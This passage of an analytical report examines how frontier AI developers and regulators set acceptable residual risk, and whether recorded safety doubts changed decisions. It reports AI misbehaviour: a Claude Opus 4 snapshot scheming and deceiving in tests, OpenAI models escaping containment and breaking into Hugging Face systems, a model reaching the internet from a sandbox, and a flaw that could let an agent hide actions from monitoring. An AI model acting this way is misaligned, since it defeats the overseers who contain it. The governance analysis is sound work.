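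Anthropic took one partial precaution with Model 2, at first using it only in parts of the company with better controls. That limits what a misaligned model could reach but does not slow the research the model speeds up. To treat the capability as fully present before the planned measures exist, Anthropic would have to stop using its best models for AI research or stop training better ones.

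## What remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides

A developer can add every safeguard it has and still face some risk. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the rest. There are four common standards for that decision:

- **Absolute ceiling.** The chance of harm must stay below a fixed figure, whatever the benefits and whatever other companies do.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The developer must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
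- **No added risk.** The developer's model must not make the world more dangerous than other developers' models already make it.
- **Benefits exceed risks.** The expected good must outweigh the expected harm.

British safety law relies heavily on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949 an English court ruled on the death of a miner when an unsupported part of a mine roadway gave way. It held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time or effort needed to remove it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive now applies the principle between two limits. For a member of the public, it generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

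Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for frontier AI. They note that an ordinary risk assessment would treat human extinction as infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh everything else, and they think ALARP eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because ALARP allows a developer to decline a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and no cost is disproportionate to reducing the chance of an infinite loss. ALARP gives a usable answer only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

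### One training run under each standard

Suppose the team behind the invented training run estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that another month of training leads to a catastrophe. Counting deaths in money, the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million. The month should also bring the public about $500 million in benefits. Two rivals are training similar models with weaker safeguards, each at a risk of 1 in 2,000. The team could still take two precautions:

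- A second monitoring system would cost $20 million and halve the risk.
- A year's delay for safety research would cost $2 billion and cut whatever risk was left by 90%.

With a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, the team must stop because its risk is ten times too high. Under ALARP, it can continue once it has built the second monitor. The monitor costs four times the $5 million it is expected to save, and this company treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only if it exceeds ten times the saving. After that, a delay would cost $2 billion to save another $4.5 million, over 400 times the saving, so it isn't required. If benefits only have to exceed risks, the team can continue at once, because the benefits are fifty times the expected loss.

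"No added risk" could mean that the run is no riskier than rivals' runs, or that it doesn't raise the total risk. The run is five times safer than either rival's, so it meets the first standard. But the two rivals together already pose a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and the run would raise that total by a tenth. Under the second standard, the developer would have to stop, unless stopping would raise the rivals' combined risk by more than a tenth, for example by sending them customers and staff.

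The weakest number here is the 1 in 10,000. If every risk estimate, including those for the rivals, could be a hundred times too high or too low, the verdicts are:

| Standard | Run's risk is 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| ALARP | Continue | Add the monitor, then continue | Add the monitor and wait a year |
| No riskier than rivals | Continue | Continue | Continue |
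| Benefits exceed risks | Continue | Continue | Stop |

Only the comparison with rivals gives the same result in every column. If a shared mistake makes all the estimates a hundred times too low, the developer is still five times safer than its rivals, even though its risk is 1 in 100. This standard is the easiest to meet for a developer that does not know how dangerous its model is, which is a good reason to distrust the standard. ALARP becomes more demanding as the estimated risk rises, but it sets no upper limit on the remaining risk.

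A developer needs to choose its standard for acceptable risk before seeing the risk estimate, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that lets it continue. If the standard is a ceiling on risk, it also needs to specify whether the ceiling applies per decision or per year. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 per decision, a company that makes 50 such decisions a year could run a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. Comparing benefits with risks could justify a model that endangers people who gain nothing from it, while a ceiling limits the risk to them however much others benefit.

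### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has moved away from an absolute ceiling on risk. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", regardless of what competitors did. Version 3, announced in February 2026 after more than two years of experience with the policy, dropped this unconditional commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

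Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, treats a unilateral pause as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument holds only if a pause would add more risk from rivals than it removes, and the policy does not estimate how much it would add.

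Two commitments to delay survive, both for "highly capable" models:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good.

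"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed that threshold. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitor is careless, although Anthropic rewrote the policy for that situation. In cases outside the two commitments, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic now relies mainly on comparing benefits with risks. Its risk reports must analyse the absolute risk left after safeguards for each threat, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can elect directors, must also approve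 the report. This extra approval is sensible because comparison with other developers' models is the easiest standard to meet. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, which presumably includes judging whether that comparison played a major role.

None of this has to happen in public before a training run. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months on models it already sells or uses. Its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant development decisions but does not have to publish the reasons.

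The policy has also become less specific about uncertainty. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold safety buffer in its testing rules with informal estimates of how further training would change a model's results. It thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That is an odd justification, since not knowing the right size is a reason to make the buffer generous. For models that can automate research, version 3.4 recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may by then have done much of the risk analysis and could have tampered with the evidence.

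OpenAI has two overlapping documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the first as the foundation of its approach and the second as an application of it to legal duties. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the residual risk, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. That version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Since September 2026, senior leaders have also been able to veto a training run.

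OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for them. OpenAI is more specific about uncertainty. It treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, and adds a safety margin. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. DeepMind's scheming case gives only a four-month limit, and would have been much better with a list of such conditions.

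Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives safety cases the most direct role. Under the February 2025 version, quoted in Collman, Rogero and Brewer's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, DeepMind may release a model that has reached a dangerous capability level to the general public only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. That body decides what counts as adequate, and the rule covers release but not training.

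### What the law adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to regulating this decision. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define in advance what risk they will accept, with a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. They must also give the EU's AI Office a written justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. OpenAI's wording follows the Code closely. Because each company chooses its own criteria, the Code can hold a company to them but doesn't ensure that they are strict.

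California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving the state power to verify their claims. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might therefore break the law by calling a risk "very low" while privately doubting it, but openly accepting a high risk would not violate the ban on misleading statements.

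New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's.

| Rule | Standard for remaining risk | What authors must say about uncertainty | Who accepts the risk |
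|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Benefits must justify it; comparison with rivals allowed | Absolute risk left for each threat | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also board and trust |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards must match the capability level | How well the safeguards work, in an internal report | Chief executive or delegate |
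| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | "Acceptable levels", with a safety margin | When the justification would fail | OpenAI; its Irish board oversees for the EU |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) | An "adequate" safety case | Left to the safety case | A corporate governance body |
| EU Code of Practice | Company's own criteria, set in advance | Safety margin, and when the justification would fail | The company |
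| California's SB 53 | Company's own framework | Nothing materially misleading | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company's own framework | Similar to California | The company |

None of the seven specifies an acceptable probability of catastrophe or requires a company to get outside approval before a training run. By comparison, the operator of a British offshore oil platform cannot start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

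### Do the frameworks claim too much?

Collman and colleagues, writing in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series but not on the institute's behalf, reviewed five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk was acceptable or included a procedure for assigning probabilities. They argue that these omissions imply unjustified confidence, because a company that guards only against the dangers on its list is treating all others as negligible.

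A dangerous model that passes its tests gets none of the protections that companies describe for dangerous models. Collman and colleagues make this plain by adding words the companies left out. DeepMind described its approach for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and Collman and colleagues insert "we assess to" before "pose".

Collman and colleagues found another gap in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would be a reason to leave it out, but that a lack of understanding is not a reason to do so.

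Under one proposal, each company would estimate the total risk of its approach, including dangers it has not thought of, and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The proposal is modeled on industries such as oil, where managers either sign off on a documented risk or plan how to reduce it. After an accident or near miss, investigators try to record whatever nobody had expected.

Two of their complaints are now somewhat weaker. OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound, and Anthropic now publishes an overall rating and has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The central complaint still holds because the current frameworks don't specify an acceptable probability.

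Even a guess at the risk from unknown dangers would let outsiders see whether a company is accepting a chance of 1 in a million or 1 in 100, which they can't learn from current ratings. A company could object that any such figure would be invented. Collman and colleagues accept that it might be a guess, but note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it halt. NASA can make these estimates more easily, because its engineers can test components and count past launches.

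Collman and colleagues also believe that anyone who created superintelligence with current knowledge would most likely cause a disaster. Someone who shares that belief can reach a decision without a better framework. But their criticism of the frameworks would apply equally if the true risk were 1%.

### Repairs from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers borrowed the safety case without the methods that make it work. They give several examples of misreadings:

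- One published template supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, and has no argument for why that evidence is enough.
- One influential proposal would turn accepted safety arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases exist to let each developer argue from its own system.
- The same proposal would have reviewers weigh a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Britain's defence ministry had already considered risk cases and rejected them.
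- Another paper suggests a separate safety case for pre-training, which splits up decisions that affect one another.

The first example is a real fault. The complaint about risk cases is weaker, because a ministry's rejection is not in itself a reason against them. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case also found ten new defeaters by trying to show that the system was unsafe. A company needs some argument before it starts pre-training, but it could write that argument as the first version of a single case and update it at each later decision.

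Their repairs begin with a list of hazards at the start of development. The team removes each hazard if it can, and otherwise reduces its likelihood or severity. It logs who must do what about each one. A "risk owner" then either accepts the remaining risk or puts more resources into reducing it. In their example about biological weapons, a developer cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds another layer of training because refusals are imperfect, and has someone accept the remaining risk.

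Naming a risk owner would be especially useful for a training run, because one person would be answerable before the run starts. But Feakins and colleagues also say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. A risk owner at an AI company would be making that decision for people who had no say in it.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineers' methods carry over to advanced AI. Long is a doctoral student in the same University of York safety assurance community as Feakins and colleagues. Engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then describe the conditions in which the system will operate. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work. A model that writes programs, starts other models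 and persuades people, for example, has no obvious boundary. The objection applies far more to analysing the hazards of the model itself than to keeping a log or naming an owner, which require no theory of intelligence.

### Should safety cases set the pace?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against using safety cases to control the speed of AI development at present. Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The paper opposes a rule that would require a company to convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and to halt development until it has answered their concerns. The argument has eight premises, and each has a reply.

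Westover says a company can do harm without deploying anything, because thieves could steal its methods and build a dangerous model themselves. Supporters of the rule can widen it to cover security and training, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs already do. That would help with stolen weights but less with stolen ideas, since an employee can memorize a training technique and take it elsewhere, which no single run's safety case covers.

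Westover also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A developer can answer this objection with a safety margin, but only if capability grows smoothly rather than in jumps.

Another worry is that nobody will believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, shows that it is serious, which would help countries reach an agreement. A sudden pause later might leave countries too little time to negotiate. Published thresholds with an independent judge would be more believable than a bare promise, but less believable than a pause already under way. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position.

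Westover's central premise is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Greenblatt's calculation about scheming supports this. One reply is that control arguments may still work for models that are dangerous but cannot yet defeat their safeguards. More basically, the premise alone does not count against the rule. If the developer bears the burden of proof and nobody can meet it, the rule stops development, which is close to what Westover wants.

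The argument therefore holds only if auditors under pressure will accept cases they should reject. Westover expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". METR's record with Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR accepted the misalignment rating for Claude Opus 4.6 despite significant problems in the argument for it, but found Anthropic's rating for automated research inadequately supported.

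Supporters could reply that the law should give auditors independence, access and the power to refuse. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists outside audits and embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the legal measures that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now proposes. They would be right, but today's auditors do not have those powers.

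Without a clear standard for a good case, auditors might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Other industries have the same problem, since their regulators also judge arguments instead of checking compliance with rules. Published guidance and written reasons for each verdict would limit favouritism, though those industries had decades of accidents to learn from when they wrote theirs.

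Westover adds that blocking only dangerous deployments gives companies a reason to keep models private and to avoid tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public would know less. Companies would gain less by hiding a model if a rule also required a safety case for training and internal use, and that rule could require the tests too.

Westover's last premise, by contrast, is that the rule might stop development for too long, so that an adversary builds powerful AI first and everyone waits longer for the benefits. In the invented example, each month of training is worth $500 million to the public, so a year's pause costs $6 billion. To be worth that, the pause would have to cut the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe by at least six percentage points. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a far smaller cut would justify the pause.

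On the adversary, Westover answers that the United States is several months ahead of China, and that the lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by the same group, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. A lead of several months would not cover that, so Lifland concludes that such a slowdown probably requires international coordination.

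### Limits that do not depend on a safety case

Westover would start with blunter limits on AI research itself. Governments could ban companies from doing this research with models less than six months old, or with models made after January 2026. They could also limit the computing power companies use for it, perhaps to 10% of the level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Westover would then seek an international ban on AI until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

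Limits like these are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a model's date or count chips without judging an argument. But they carry at least as much danger of stopping too long as safety cases, which let a company resume once it has good evidence. They also only postpone the hard judgement, because somebody would eventually have to decide whether the science was good enough to lift the ban, and would face the same pressure to say yes. The strongest point in Westover's favour is that researchers would have had time to develop that science by then.

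Amodei prefers a milder limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and so is not a fixed probability. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The waiting period gives testers time whether the risk is small or large, though two weeks is not much time to investigate something like sandbagging.

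A government can use both safety cases and limits on computing power. A limit would slow the growth of risks that nobody understands, and a safety case could still stop a run that was within the limit but looked dangerous.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

If one rule applied to every developer, no company could defend a risky run by saying that its rivals would go ahead anyway. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a starting point for such a rule. It argues that keeping people in control is the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

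Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two principles from OpenAI. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground, which resembles Anthropic's reasoning for version 3 of its policy. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate.

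The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for this measure and publishes OpenAI's measurements, even though they show competitors where the company stands. Companies could compare these figures only if they measured them on the same text, preferably text that none of their models had seen in training.

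A measured threshold partly answers Westover's worry about pressure, because an executive cannot change a measured 6.7 back to 7.4 by arguing. But the threshold only determines when a company has to make a safety case. Somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that judgement would be subject to the same pressure.

Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is harsh, but limits that "evolve" can rise whenever a company is about to reach them. The proposal also doesn't specify the first threshold, so a company could endorse it today without changing its plans.

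It is also unclear who would set the limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Every member of such a body would have a reason to want thresholds that stopped its rivals first. The brokers' regulator has a check on such self-interest because it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that must approve its rules. A body for AI companies would need a similar authority above it, with enough technical staff to recognize a weak safety case.

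## Whether stated doubts have changed decisions

A developer can record its doubts honestly and still do exactly what it had planned. A caveat changed a decision if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody put the doubt on record before the decision.
- The decision-makers gave it as a reason.
- They acted differently from their plan.

The first condition is needed because a company can nearly always find a doubt afterwards to explain a choice it made for other reasons. The third stops a company from taking credit for what it would have done anyway. The test is strict, and it misses cases where an executive reads a worrying draft and postpones a run without telling anyone why.

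Stated doubts can also change a decision to different degrees. In the invented training run, suppose the reviewers had meant to approve four more weeks when the critic complained about the monitor. They could approve the four weeks and file the complaint (no change), approve the run but disconnect the cluster from the internet (an added safeguard), let the run finish but keep the model from customers until someone has retested the monitor (a delayed or restricted release), or halt the training (a stopped run, even if it restarts a week later).

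### The order of documents and decisions

Many published assessments appear too late for outsiders to use them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its sabotage report days afterwards. METR's review of that report came later still, and METR counted the model's weeks of public use as evidence. Other cases follow a similar order:

| Decision | Date | Document | Publication |
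|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | First model card | Mid-April 2025 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | System card | Same day |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | October 2025 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Sabotage report | Days later |
| OpenAI resumes frontier training | 1 October 2026 | Account of what it had changed | 23 October 2026 |

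The practice of stating doubts only after acting is older than AI companies. Physicists at Los Alamos dated the caveat in LA-602 thirteen months after the Trinity test. Anthropic does this partly by design, because its risk reports cover models it already sells or uses.

A document's publication date does not show when the company's staff learned what was in it. Anthropic's executives may well have known the main findings about Opus 4.6 before they released it. But METR's objection that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough could have led to better tests before release, and the model already had customers when METR published it. A company could clear up the timing, without revealing any secrets, by publishing the date its decision-makers received each assessment.

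### Advice, delays and restricted releases

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to customers or inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card for the finished model.

Only the first condition is clearly met here, although the case looks like a success for a written warning. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it then reduced with more training. It would probably have trained the model further whatever Apollo advised, since early snapshots normally get more training before release. Apollo had not tested the final version, and Anthropic wrote that it was not confident how much the model had improved. So Apollo's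 warning may have contributed to the extra training, but the remaining doubt did not delay the release.

OpenAI did delay its first open-weight language model in several years that summer. Anyone can download and run such a model. Analytics Insight quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are released, they can't be recalled". This is a good reason to demand more certainty before release, because the company cannot switch the model off if it later discovers a problem. The outlet also cites unnamed sources who thought a research breakthrough had contributed to the delay. If they were right, OpenAI might have waited even without doubts about safety. It released the model in August 2025.

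In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, giving it to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work instead of selling it generally. Anthropic said it did this because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and added that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company therefore changed how it released a model for a stated safety reason, but that reason was an ability that tests had demonstrated, not a doubt that they had failed to settle. Anthropic also had doubts about the model's alignment, but gave them less weight in this decision than its hacking ability.

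Model 2 is harder to classify. Anthropic's early limits on internal use were a safety precaution. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release this internal model, which is different from cancelling it. A company may keep a model private because it costs too much to run or a better one is nearly ready, so the lack of a release is weak evidence that doubt prevented one.

### OpenAI's first pause

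In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI responded in stages, for different reasons. The incident clearly caused the first stage. Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Staff then reviewed that work item by item to decide what could safely restart.

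On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI halted some "internal activities" because it could not rule the capability out, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

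On 18 August OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) presented it as upcoming.

OpenAI attributed these changes to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent, according to an August report by Fortune (2026). Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each contributed to the two-week pause. A company embarrassed by a break-in has a reason to present its response as foresight, but OpenAI also had a genuine second reason to act. Its *Preparedness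 Framework* required safeguards for a "Critical" model while it was still in development, a requirement that Fortune describes as a commitment to pause.

The restrictions on Astra pass the test more clearly. The doubt came first, OpenAI gave it as a reason, and work stopped that would otherwise have continued. OpenAI acted without being sure that Astra was dangerous. In effect, it applied precautionary treatment during development, whereas earlier examples had mostly concerned release.

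The pause was narrow. OpenAI made clear that it had not stopped all its research, training or products. Within the affected work, it set several conditions for restarting:

- **Isolation.** Programs that run code written by a model needed stronger sandboxes, and a single breach must not open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra it covered every use with tools.
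- **Alignment.** The largest run needed "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. OpenAI did not specify how much.

OpenAI's monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them into the stronger environments, and safety and alignment research had priority.

The release delay was short. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra, about four weeks after announcing the concern. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it even though the evidence had confirmed the doubt, which is consistent with a framework that allows dangerous models with sufficient safeguards. The doubt delayed the release and led to added protection, but did not prevent it.

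Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, which had supported the delay. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, which could make it stronger. But outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's next threshold if the company rewrites the current one soon after a model first reaches it. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its own commitment to pause.

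### The second pause

On 20 September an internal research model gained limited access to the internet from a training environment meant to block it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives the date as 2 September, probably by mistake. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer.

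This pause was wider than the August one. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI would restart after it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing, in which people or AI models attack the safeguards. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes a looser condition, that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to "hit pause" again.

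OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that had reached the internet and planned a new run with improvements to alignment. This is the clearest known case of a company abandoning a frontier run for safety reasons. It suggests that OpenAI saw a problem beyond the sandbox, since otherwise it could have fixed the sandbox and resumed from the last checkpoint.

The other work restarted on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day suspension, counting from the incident. The suspension lasted six days counting from the announcement. OpenAI published its training guidelines midway through those six days, but the public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October.

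By then OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training and tightened its security. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. The exercise was therefore a serious test, but it doesn't show how many flaws the agents missed.

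The incident also exposed a problem with the August safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, the run continued for five times as long as the procedure allowed.

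Somebody acknowledged this alert, so the automatic pause in OpenAI's September guidelines would not have helped. OpenAI had foreseen the general problem, monitored for it and written down what staff should do, but the run still continued. A written doubt can lead a company to adopt a safeguard, but the company still has to make sure the safeguard works.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, before the resumption became public. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they wrote that they had not verified the fixes. In this case, recorded doubts led to added safeguards, but the company resumed training three weeks before the public could learn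 what the reviewers had found.

### Comparable steps elsewhere

In August, Axios suggested that OpenAI, by slowing Astra, could be the first frontier laboratory to commit to holding back one of its models over cyber concerns. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a comparable pause in training.

After its own incidents that summer, Anthropic raised its risk rating and described improvements to alignment and security. Its closest equivalent to a pause is a 14-day waiting period, which delays a new model's use in research but allows other training to continue.

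The nearest example from Google DeepMind is its release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. The company added protections because the model's test results had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The absence of announced pauses does not show that these companies are less careful. A company might announce no pauses because its sandbox is stronger and it has less reason to stop, or because its monitoring is worse and it notices fewer problems. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right from the lack of announcements alone.

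### The cases side by side

| Case | Doubt recorded first? | Given as a reason? | Plan changed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps more training |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, perhaps with others | Yes | Delayed release |
| Caveats about Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Perhaps internally | No known sign | No known sign | No visible change |
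| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A demonstrated danger | Yes | Probably | Restricted release |
| Model 2, 2026 | Yes, about its alignment | Unclear | No known plan to change | Kept internal |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some work stopped, release delayed |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with an incident | Yes | Runs stopped temporarily |
| OpenAI's largest run, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Start delayed |
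| METR and Redwood's review, 2026 | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Added safeguards |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | An incident | The incident | Yes | Runs stopped, one abandoned |

Only Astra and the largest run meet all three conditions with a developer's own doubt as a separate reason for holding back work. Even in those cases, the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier.

### Do only incidents stop runs?

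A simple reading of the table is that training runs stop because of incidents rather than written caveats. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an incident, as did its earlier pause in internal use of its long-horizon model. thezvi praised the company for that earlier pause but complained that people now expect misaligned models and respond "only insofar as this presents a practical issue with currently proposed deployments".

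This reading has two problems, even leaving aside any hidden cases. Most incidents did not stop a run. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents but had announced only two training pauses. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents. ABC News noted that, of the cases disclosed by mid-August, only the Hugging Face one involved a model that escaped from a closed test onto the open internet. The September incident was also a containment failure. So training stopped mainly after the developer's own barriers had failed, which bears directly on whether the next day of training is safe.

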